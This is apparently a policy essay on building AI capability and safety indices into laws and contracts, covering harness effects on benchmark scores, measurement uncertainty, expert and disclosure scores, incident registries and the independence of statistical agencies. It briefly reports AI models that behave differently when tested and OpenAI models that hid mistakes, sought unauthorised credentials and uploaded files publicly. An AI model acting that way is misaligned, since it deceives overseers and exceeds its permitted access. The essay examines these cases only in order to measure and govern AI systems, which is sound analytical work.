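A 12-hour horizon describes performance on METR's software tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it doesn't measure how long the AI itself takes. It therefore doesn't mean that a system can do half of what an employee does in a long day. A contract for software work could reasonably use it, but a labour law that covered nurses and accountants could not unless someone had shown that the time a task takes a human predicts AI success in those jobs. Nguyen and Fithian report that earlier research found a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

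They also found that, among METR's own tasks, those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, but longer tasks get steadily harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fixed threshold can still work, since it only has to separate systems on either side of it. But a clause that raised a fee each time the horizon doubled would impose the same increase for very different improvements.

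### One model, two scores

Even a carefully built index can give very different results depending on how someone runs the tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day. ARC Prize had used two different harnesses. A harness is the software and settings through which a model takes a test.

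ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one. Comparing like with like hardly changes the picture:

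| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law imposed a duty on models that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would owe the duty under one harness but not the other, whatever the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many news reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored under a different harness, the Standard one.

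ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because every model works under the same conditions. But if a law is meant to catch dangerous capabilities, the higher score is more relevant, since it shows what the model can do with its developer's tools. The regulator then relies on developers to supply a good harness. OpenAI had good reason to supply one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes the company's puzzlement at GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and the settings that raised them. A developer that would owe an expensive audit after a high score might not have looked as hard for those settings. A safer rule would test every model on both a common harness and the best one available to the regulator, and apply the threshold to the higher score.

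Taking scores from published research would not solve the problem, because researchers often don't report the settings they used. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that tested AI models. When the models had a reasoning mode, only about a fifth of the full texts disclosed whether it was on.

Hobbhahn and colleagues fix the test conditions in advance for the four question-and-answer tests in their basket. The model reasons step by step, is given no worked examples, and runs at a set level of randomness. MMLU-Pro needs only one run, and the other scores are averages of three. They suggest that the regulator could also supply the testing software. Their rules for agent tests are looser, requiring a command line, a Python tool and a way to edit files, and they accept that these rules will need updating as harnesses improve. A five-year contract would also have to allow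 for such updates, or by the end models would be tested with obsolete software.

### Thresholds when the measurement is uncertain

Fixing the protocol reduces error but doesn't remove it. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their index by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores on each test. The ranking barely changed. Its measure of agreement with the original ranking, 0.966, implies that about 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. They concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes.

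Most of those pairs are far apart, though, and measurement error matters most for the few models near a threshold. Errors of 2.5 points on the tests produce an error of about 0.13 in the index. Mistral Large scores 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o. If the threshold were fixed at GPT-4o's score of 0.99, Mistral Large would pass about 35% of the time with errors of that size.

The audit contract has the same problem, since with a standard error of 2 points a model truly at 158 has about a one in six chance of owing an audit. The parties can reduce that chance by using the ends of an uncertainty interval instead of the published value. A 90% interval extends about 3.3 points either side, so requiring its lower end to exceed 160 means waiting for a published value of 163.3. Their choice has a large effect on who bears the errors:

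| The duty begins when | Chance that a model truly at 158 owes an audit | Chance that a model truly at 162 avoids one |
|---|---|---|
| The published value is above 160 | 16% | 16% |
| The lower end of the interval is above 160 | 0.4% | 74% |
| The upper end of the interval is above 160 | 74% | 0.4% |

The right choice depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose a needless audit costs $2 million, while skipping a needed one exposes the bank to an expected loss of $18 million. The parties' combined expected loss is lowest if the audit goes ahead whenever there is at least a 10% chance that the model is truly above 160. If they have no other information about the model, the chance reaches 10% at a published value of about 157.4, so they could write that number into the contract without mentioning intervals. A mistaken ban on releasing a model could cost the developer far more, so the developer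 would have a stronger case for using the lower end of the interval.

The interval around a measurement can be wide. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The model would exceed a 12-hour threshold on the central figure but fall below it at the lower end of the interval. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Twelve hours is close to that limit, so a drafter who wanted that threshold would do better to pay for longer tasks first.

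A rule based on the lower end of the interval also rewards poor measurement. If a developer allows only brief testing, the interval widens and its lower end falls, which can keep the model under the threshold. A contract that uses the lower end should set a minimum amount of testing. It should also fix the number of attempts and require the developer to submit their average. Otherwise, the developer could submit only the lowest result. If a model's true score is 162, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of three independent attempts will score below 160.

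### Choices made after seeing the data

Parties also have to agree on which months and data the index uses, and the choice can change the result. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of AI service prices, adjusted for model capability. A company might want such an index in a long contract so that its fees fall as AI gets cheaper.

Zhu tried to estimate the price of a completed task by comparing prices within a moving window of months. With a 7-month window, the estimated price rose fast enough to more than double in a year, but with a 13-month window it fell by about 38% a year. The two series start in different months, which could explain part of the difference, and both margins of error are wide enough that the true change could be zero. Zhu concluded that the data could not show whether the price was rising or falling, and withdrew an earlier finding that it had stopped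 falling. Researchers can leave the question unresolved, but a supplier whose contract used either series to set the price would still have had to issue an invoice based on it.

The choice of final month also affected the result. The first version of Zhu's paper covered prices up to August 2026 and found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, was falling by about 52% a year. The revised version stopped at July and found a fall of about 40%. On a fee of $100,000 that followed the index for a year, the difference would be about $12,000. Zhu had a good reason for the change, because the August prices came from a different source and the typical model priced in both months had not become cheaper. But Zhu made the change after seeing the August result, and disclosed this. If a contract had used the index, the revision would have raised the supplier's fee, and the customer would have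 had grounds to suspect it.

The choice of tests had a similar effect. Zhu measured capability with 64 tests, including ten that link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs that models might have seen the questions during training. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but under one of Zhu's three methods it cut the estimated annual fall in price from 59% to 32%. The effect was smaller under the method Zhu had specified in advance, and could have been due to chance.

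A price adjustment depends on how far apart the models are on the capability scale, and two versions of the scale can rank models in the same order but space them differently. A threshold fixed at a number such as 160 has the same problem. A threshold defined by a reference model is safer in this respect because it depends only on whether the new model ranks above or below the reference model.

The parties to a contract should fix the window, the end date, the tests and the data source before anyone has seen the results. They should also agree beforehand on who can depart from these rules and on what evidence, because they should expect to meet a case that the rules get wrong. Zhu, for example, set a rule in advance for deciding whether to keep August, then overruled it. The rule had kept August because it checked how much of the price movement came from newly observed models, and it missed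 the change of source, which had replaced nearly every price listing.

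## Building a safety index

The worst harms that a safety index has to reflect are rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, that happens about 100 times, but someone who tests the model with 1,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Capability is easier to measure because a model that solves half its tasks gives the tester plenty of successes and failures to count.

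Harm also depends on how people use a model and on the safeguards around it. A model might refuse a request in its developer's app, where a filter checks the answers, but comply after someone downloads a copy and removes the safeguards. A safety score therefore applies to one version of a model with one set of safeguards. Much of the evidence, such as usage logs and internal test results, belongs to the developer.

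Existing measures rely on things that are easier to observe: what experts think of a company, what the company publishes, and how its model answers test prompts.

### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives AI developers letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous models), existential safety (a company's preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

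The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew about, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

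| Company | Score | Overall grade | Highest domain grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

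A high grade would show that several well-informed people had read the same evidence and approved of the company's practices. Experts can consider things that a test would miss. For example, they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its written policy on whistleblowers was reasonable.

The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and assumes it is true. It also acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little on safety from one that publishes little. Mistral came last and did not answer the survey. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company responded that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify.

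Some of the indicators would be odd to put in a law. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could be very careful and still disagree with that statement.

A court could read the evidence but could not reproduce the grades, because another seven experts might choose different weights and the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential. The published letter grades are not enough to check the final average either. Anthropic's six domain grades average 2.55, but its overall score is 2.66, presumably because the institute averaged the exact scores behind the letters.

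OpenAI's result shows how easily this could cause a dispute. A C+ is worth 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28. The institute's table gives the company a C, but the text of the same report gives it a C+, so if a contract required a C+, each side could quote the report in its favour. If four experts graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C, its overall score would have been 2.31, enough for a C+.

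### Disclosure scores

It is easier to check whether a company has published something than whether it is careful. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The indicators cover the data and computing used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and effects. In the latest edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

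A high score means that outsiders can learn a lot about how a company builds and distributes its models. It doesn't show that the models are safe, because a developer could document a dangerous model thoroughly. The score would suit a law that requires disclosure, but it would be a poor basis for one that rewards safety.

A regulator could reproduce much of the score by looking for the same documents, provided someone had archived them, but would still have to judge whether each disclosure was detailed enough. Being able to check a score is useful when someone questions the scorer's motives. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google, one of the companies scored, after the scores were final. Anyone suspicious of Google's score can compare it with what Google has published.

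Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The headline called this a plunge in transparency, but the article advised caution because Stanford had changed the criteria, adding indicators and making several others stricter. Stanford had also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the 2025 average would have been about 45. A duty triggered by a drop in the industry average could therefore have taken effect partly because Stanford added two secretive companies.

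### Tests of model behaviour

AILuminate, from the AI testing consortium MLCommons, measures how often a model fails to resist prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including help with chemical and biological weapons. Vanschoren (2025) reported in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that many models failed more than 10% of the time.

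A good result shows that the model resisted most of the test's prompts under test conditions. An attacker can try other prompts, spread a request over several conversations or use a copy without safeguards. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. A model that refused every request would presumably get an excellent score, so a contract that rewards the score should also require the model to answer harmless questions.

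A regulator could rerun AILuminate's public prompts on the same version of the model with the same safeguards. AILuminate also has private prompts, which make it harder for developers to prepare their models for the test. A court would need the administrator's cooperation to check the private prompts, and showing them to the developer during a lawsuit would spoil them for future use. The court could instead appoint an expert to examine them confidentially.

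Vanschoren, who also worked on the capability index proposed for Article 51, wrote his study for the same Joint Research Centre series. It is likewise outside advice, not Commission policy. He recommends using safety tests alongside capability tests, because a model with unremarkable general abilities can still provide useful help with an attack. Safety testing is expensive, so he suggests two stages. Every model would first get cheap tests of general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that scored high enough on capability, or that developers intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then get detailed safety tests.

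Testing in two stages saves money but partly undermines the purpose of safety tests. A model with modest general ability and unusual skill at hacking could fall below the capability threshold, raise no concern about manipulation or loss of control, and never be given the cybersecurity test. Adding a short test for each serious risk to the first stage would reduce this problem but cost more.

Vanschoren found that cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, but that tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. His example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which measures capability and doesn't show whether a system would resist human control. He concludes that a simple numerical score does not give a complete picture of a model's risks. This is a serious objection to basing a legal duty on a safety index alone.

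### How well common tests cover the risks in the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. It names four risks these developers must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. It also lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that can contribute to these risks.

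*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) measured how much of this list six tests covered. Developers commonly report five of the tests, and the sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each of the tests' 194,955 questions with any capabilities and tendencies the question tested. The researchers chose Gemini after comparing its labels with human labels for 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

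| Risk | Related questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuasion and deception |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

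The 88.2% for manipulation is much less impressive than it looks, because most of it consists of questions about social bias and questions that a model might answer falsely, which count as tests of its tendency to make things up. The true share is also probably lower, because the total adds up the categories and one question can belong to several. Most of the 844 questions on loss of control test whether a model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams.

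The smallest numbers are also uncertain. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern weapons, a random sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the comparison with human labels provides little evidence of how well Gemini recognises weapons questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for classification errors to change their conclusion, which seems right for the overall pattern.

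Their study covers the tests that developers commonly publicise, not the best ones available. It leaves out AILuminate and the confidential tests run by organisations such as METR. A count of questions also doesn't measure their quality, since 17 good questions about weapons could be more informative than thousands of bad ones. But if a drafter built a safety index from these six tests and weighted every question equally, 59% of it would come from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

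A safety index might mostly measure general capability rather than safety. Prandi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that general capability often explains high scores on safety tests. If so, a developer could raise its safety score by building a more capable model, and a law that relaxed audits for models with high safety scores would relax them for the most capable models.

### When an average hides a failure

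Suppose a safety index scores developers from 0 to 100 in five domains, and one developer gets 90 in four of them but 20 in preventing help with biological weapons. Its average is 76, so it would pass a rule requiring an average of 75. Averaging is reasonable if strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another, but protecting users' privacy does nothing to prevent a biological attack.

An average also affects where the developer spends its money. Raising the four good scores from 90 to 95 adds 4 points to the average, the same as raising the bad one from 20 to 40. If the small improvements are cheaper, the developer will make those.

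A minimum of, say, 60 in every domain would catch the failure, but it would be more sensitive to measurement error than an average, since one unlucky score is enough to fail. Suppose a developer's true score is 65 in each of five domains, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer has about a 58% chance of scoring below 60 in at least one domain, but only about a 1% chance of averaging below 60.

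Scoring each company by its lowest grade has another drawback. In the Future of Life Institute's index, existential safety is the lowest grade, or ties for the lowest, at all nine companies, so the other five domains would make no difference to the result. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in this edition, but under this method its F in existential safety would have left it level with the five companies below it.

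A contract could require a minimum average score and minimum scores in the few domains where failure would be catastrophic. The parties should pay for more testing in those domains, because an error in a single score there can determine whether the system meets the requirements. They should also publish the domain scores, so that a customer who cares about one kind of harm need not rely on the average.

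### Counting incidents

A public body could also count past harm, as governments do with road accidents. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents involving AI systems with advanced cyber abilities. In their open letter, described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they also called for common containment standards and said the registry should eventually become public. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

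The registry would cover only part of what people mean by safety. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers would belong in it, but a chatbot that encouraged someone to harm themselves probably would not. Allegations of that kind of harm lowered some companies' grades in the Future of Life Institute's index.

The number of reported incidents depends on how many happen and what share people report. If 100 incidents happen in one year and companies report 20% of them, the registry records 20. If 60 happen the next year and companies report half, it records 30. The count rises by 50% even though the number of incidents falls by 40%.

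In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI's models had, among other things, hidden mistakes, sought credentials they were not authorised to have and uploaded files to the public internet. A registry that counted incidents by disclosure date would have shown a jump that week, even though no new incidents had occurred. Counting them by the date they happened would avoid the jump, but the registry would have to revise its earlier figures.

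If a high incident count triggered penalties, developers would have a reason to report less, like the police departments Campbell described, which improved their figures by not recording complaints. A law could instead penalise companies for failing to report and require inspectors to check a random sample of their logs. If the inspectors found ten incidents and the company had reported four of them, a registry count of 30 would suggest a true total of about 75. An estimate based on ten incidents would be very rough, but it would give a regulator some idea of whether a rising count meant more harm or better reporting.

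## How statistical agencies are kept independent

People who inspect a developer's incident logs or score its models need protection from that developer and from anyone else with a stake in the result. Statistical agencies, the public bodies that produce official figures under legal guarantees of professional independence, need similar protection from governments. Ministers want to report low inflation and many new jobs, and the people who calculate those figures work for the state.

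### What the protections prevent

Suppose a price index is about to show 6% inflation a month before an election, and a minister would prefer 4%. The minister could ask the statistical agency to leave out fuel, or replace its head with someone more compliant. The minister could also delay publication until after the election, or announce a favorable detail the day before the release, when nobody can check it against the other figures.

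Statistical laws are meant to protect agencies from political interference. The agency chooses its own methods and publishes them, so economists would notice if it dropped fuel from a price index. Its head usually serves a fixed term, and some laws also limit the grounds for dismissal. The agency announces release dates well in advance, so a delay is easy to notice. Only a few officials see the figures early, and they can't discuss them in public before the release.

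Two more protections concern the businesses and households that supply the data. A legal power to collect data stops a company from withholding information that might embarrass it, although many American surveys are voluntary. Confidentiality gives people a reason to answer truthfully. A shop that hides some sales from the tax office can still give statisticians the real total, because they are not allowed to pass it on.

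### Which rules bind

The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) contains most of these protections. Agencies should choose their methods on "strictly professional considerations", explain their sources, and use individual data only for statistics. They may also comment publicly when someone misuses their figures. But the Assembly only "endorses" the principles in a nonbinding resolution, so a worker whose raise depended on a manipulated index could not enforce them in court.

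The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005 and has had 16 principles since its 2017 revision (Croatian Bureau of Statistics, *Code of practice of European Statistics*). Its first principle requires statistical agencies to be independent from private companies as well as from other parts of government (Liechtenstein National Administration, *Statistical quality principles of the European Statistics Code of Practice*). This independence covers the choice of methods and data sources and the timing of releases (Statistics Poland, *The European Statistics Code of Practice*, 2025).

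The European Statistics Code of Practice is mainly a standard for reviewers. The binding law is Regulation 223/2009, which defines the quality criteria for European statistics (Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *European Statistics Code of Practice*). A 2015 amendment gives the heads of national statistical offices sole responsibility for methods and releases, and requires governments to appoint and dismiss them using only professional criteria.

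In the United States, the White House budget office's Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 requires statistical agencies to publish relevant and timely figures, work accurately and objectively, and keep respondents' data confidential. Congress wrote the directive into the Evidence Act and asked for detailed regulations (AERA's *OMB Issues Final Trust Regulation Rule* (2024)). The resulting Trust Regulation took effect in December 2024. It binds the agencies' parent departments as well as the country's 16 recognised statistical agencies (Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025)).

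Under the Trust Regulation, a department must let its agency choose its own methods and publish figures without outside officials approving the content. The agency must announce each year's regular release dates before the year begins. Department staff can't comment publicly on a figure before its release unless the agency's head has authorised them to.

A department that breaks these rules risks little more than embarrassment. Its inspector general must review compliance at least every three years, but the first regular reviews cannot begin before 10 December 2026. The chief statistician, who coordinates the agencies from the budget office, then posts the resulting recommendations online. Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, called the regulation a big step forward but was waiting to see whether anyone could enforce it (Federal News Network's *OMB regulation sets standards for ‘trustworthy’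 government statistics* (2024)). The regulation also does not prohibit dismissing an agency's head.

The confidentiality statute, CIPSEA, is much stricter. An official who wilfully discloses confidential statistical data, such as a shop's answers to a survey, can face five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. American law protects a statistician's choice of method only through an inspector's report.

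### Argentina's price index

In early 2007, Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute, and took control of the calculation. INDEC kept publishing the index, but it soon showed much less inflation than private economists found.

The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, his indexes roughly matched the official ones. In Argentina, he found inflation of about 20% a year, while the official rate was about 8%. Supermarket prices cover only part of household spending, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap, since the method worked in the other four countries.

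At those rates, a wage that followed the official index for three and a half years would have lost about 31% of its buying power. The government, meanwhile, had issued bonds linked to the price index, so a lower figure reduced what it owed. (It had also issued securities linked to economic growth.)

Argentina's government fined private economists in 2011 for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress then began announcing an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 and lifted the censure only in 2016, after a new government rebuilt the index. Outsiders had exposed the problem with the official inflation figure years earlier, but they had no power to correct it, and contracts used that figure.

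Outsiders can expose interference with a price index because anyone can look up the price of milk. They can also check some AI capability scores by paying for access to the model and running public tests. A safety score based on a developer's internal records would be much harder to check, so similar interference could go unnoticed for longer.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over Greece's statistical office in 2010, after years of unreliable deficit figures. That November, the office raised its estimate of the government's 2009 deficit from 13.6% of national income to 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure without the reservations it had attached to earlier ones.

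Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit figure, which his critics blamed for harsher austerity. Judges eventually dropped that charge, but in 2017 an appeals court convicted him of breach of duty for not asking his office's board to approve the figures and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European Code already gave the head of a statistical office sole responsibility for such decisions. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial because its supreme court had not explained why it refused to send a question about EU law to the EU's Court of Justice.

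A protected term would not have helped Georgiou, since the case continued long after he left office in 2015. His successors could also see that they might face a similar case if they published an unwelcome figure. The administrator of an AI index would face some of the same risk from developers, which can afford long lawsuits. A law that relied on the index should therefore protect the administrator's staff from personal liability for figures they publish in good faith, and pay for their defence.

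### The United States since August 2025

In August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions to the previous two months. President Donald Trump accused its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the report and dismissed her. He offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). The job's four-year term (Smith, *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*) did not prevent her dismissal.

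Senate confirmation better protected the independence of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran the bureau until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined the bureau in 2015, and a former commissioner welcomed his appointment.

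Economists, including McEntarfer, broadly agree that there is no sign of interference in the data, according to Sada El-Balad's *واشنطن بوست : الاقتصاد الأمريكي أضاف وظائف أقل عن السابق*, an Arabic summary of a Washington Post report. In September 2025, the month after the dismissal, the bureau announced that employers had created 911,000 fewer jobs than it had thought, its largest downward revision on record.

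On 4 December 2026, the bureau reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, whereas economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000 (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026)). An agency adjusting its results to please the president would almost certainly not have published these figures. But they are weaker evidence against small distortions, which could go unnoticed in such volatile data.

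The damage to the bureau's capacity is easier to see. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. Because it lacked resources, the bureau collected fewer prices for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. The 43-day government shutdown in 2025 also prevented it from publishing an unemployment rate for October, the first such gap in its history, and monthly inflation rates for October and November.

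Underfunding began under earlier administrations of both parties, so it isn't necessarily a form of political pressure. But it affects a contract the same way whatever the motive, and a government that wanted to weaken an index could do so by cutting its budget, without changing its method.

The limits on early access also failed in January 2026, when Trump posted a chart containing unpublished job figures about 12 hours before their release (Saphir, in *Some U.S. jobs data was posted early on Truth Social*). The White House called this inadvertent, and markets barely reacted. Officials who receive the figures early sign confidentiality agreements, but they also brief the president. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said that leaks can bring fines or even jail, though past offenders had usually got "a slap on the wrist" (CBS News' *Trump posted some U.S. jobs data before its official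 release on Friday*).

Such failures can come from the agency itself as well as from politicians. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics released price and employment data at the wrong times, and an inspector general concluded that it still needed better safeguards (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*).

Other changes since 2025 have weakened the rules around the statistical system. In July 2025, the White House budget director replaced Karin Orvis, the chief statistician who had overseen the Trust Regulation, with Mark Calabria, an economist who kept his other administration posts (FedScoop's *White House names new official to oversee federal statistical system*). The chief statistician is also supposed to follow up when an inspector finds that a department has broken the regulation.

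In August 2026, the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The policy covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national output (NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026)). The Trust Regulation still applies to the department and requires it to change any policy that obstructs its agencies' independence by 10 December 2026. Potok told NPR that the department was moving in the opposite direction.

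The Census Bureau put a political appointee in joint charge of a committee on data privacy and deleted the requirement to reject political influence from the committee's charter (Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee*). These changes make it easier to overrule career statisticians and harder for them to object, though they do not show that anyone altered a figure.

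Matsumoto has promised that the Bureau of Labor Statistics will change its data or methods only with the approval of career staff, and that it will announce any change in advance with supporting research. This promise means less if career staff risk their jobs by refusing. The administration plans to move about 50,000 federal employees into a category with weaker job protection, and Groshen fears that they will include people at the statistical agencies.

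### Independent of companies, dependent on a government

In Argentina, Greece and the United States, the pressure on statistical agencies came from the government, not from the businesses that supplied the data. A public agency that published an AI index could likewise face pressure from its own government, even if it were protected from developers. The government might have a stake in the results because it buys AI for its army, wants developers to invest in the country, or needs to show that its AI law is working.

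Suppose a capability score above 160 would delay a domestic developer's new model by six months, while a foreign rival's model was already on sale. Ministers who wanted to help the developer could do so without falsifying anything, by delaying the testing budget or replacing the head of the agency with someone who favours a less demanding test harness. With a safety index, they might prefer a high score because it would make their policy look successful. Goodhart saw this temptation in authorities that set targets.

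Complete independence from government is neither possible nor desirable. Someone has to set the agency's budget and be able to remove an incompetent head, and voters can reasonably expect elected officials to decide what the state measures. Potok described the balance between statisticians' autonomy and a president's policy aims as "a decades-long struggle". A workable division would let elected officials decide what to measure and how much to spend, while the agency decides how to measure it and when to publish. The government should also have to give reasons for dismissing the head, and a court should be able to review them.

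Outside checks on official statistics help, but they have limits. Eurostat supported Georgiou's figures but could not stop Greece from prosecuting him. Cavallo's index showed that Argentina's was wrong, but wage contracts that named the official index would not have switched to his. An outside estimate has legal effect only if the contract provides for it.

### What carries over to AI

Statistical agencies can rely on honest answers partly because a single answer has little effect on the result. If a price index uses 50,000 equally weighted prices and one shop overstates its price by 50%, the index rises by 0.001%, which adds one cent to an indexed weekly wage of $1,000. If the shop refuses to answer, the agency can replace it with another.

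If an AI developer secretly gives the tester a weaker version of its model, the score for that model is wrong. In an average of five developers, one that lowers its own score by 10 points lowers the average by 2. If a developer refuses to take part, nobody else can supply the same model. A power to compel cooperation is therefore more important for AI indices than for price indices, and it has to cover access to the model as well as answers to questions. The administrator also needs a way to check that customers get the model that was tested, for example by buying access under an ordinary account, much as a price collector can walk into a shop.

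Confidentiality is the hardest protection to transfer to AI indices. Statistical agencies publish totals and keep each company's answers confidential, but the audit contract requires a published score for a named developer, and that score creates a duty for the developer. The UN principles restrict individual data to statistical purposes, and American law explicitly excludes from those purposes any regulatory use that affects a particular respondent. An American agency that collected a developer's test results under a promise of statistical confidentiality could not use them to impose an audit on that developer.

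The agency could publish an industry average instead, but there are too few leading developers for an average to reliably hide individual scores. If three developers average 150, and the one that scored 140 knows that another scored 155, it can work out that the third also scored 155. An index that triggers duties for individual companies therefore needs a different legal basis, more like that of a vehicle inspection, where the owner expects the result to have consequences.

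The other protections need less adjustment:

| Protection | What an AI index can copy | What it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Control of method | The administrator chooses the tests and weights | Developers will need to advise on harnesses, and should do so in public |
| Appointment and dismissal | A fixed term and limited grounds for dismissal | The head should have no shares in a measured developer |
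| Release calendar | Publication dates that nobody can move for convenience | New models appear irregularly, so each needs a testing deadline |
| Limits on early access | No private warning of a score that others could act on | The developer needs a short, fixed period to report errors |
| Published methods | The formula, harness and settings are public | Some test questions have to stay secret |

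A developer that learned its model had scored 161 could use the period for reporting errors to release the model before the duty began. A contract can prevent this by making the duty apply from the date of the test, whenever the score is published. The developer should also have to put its objections in writing, and the administrator should publish them with the final score so that outsiders can see whether a complaint changed the result.

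Secret questions prevent the kind of full check that Cavallo made in Argentina. The administrator could let an independent examiner rerun the secret part of the test and publish whether the results agree. But if the government appointed both the administrator and the examiner, the rerun would add little protection against the government.

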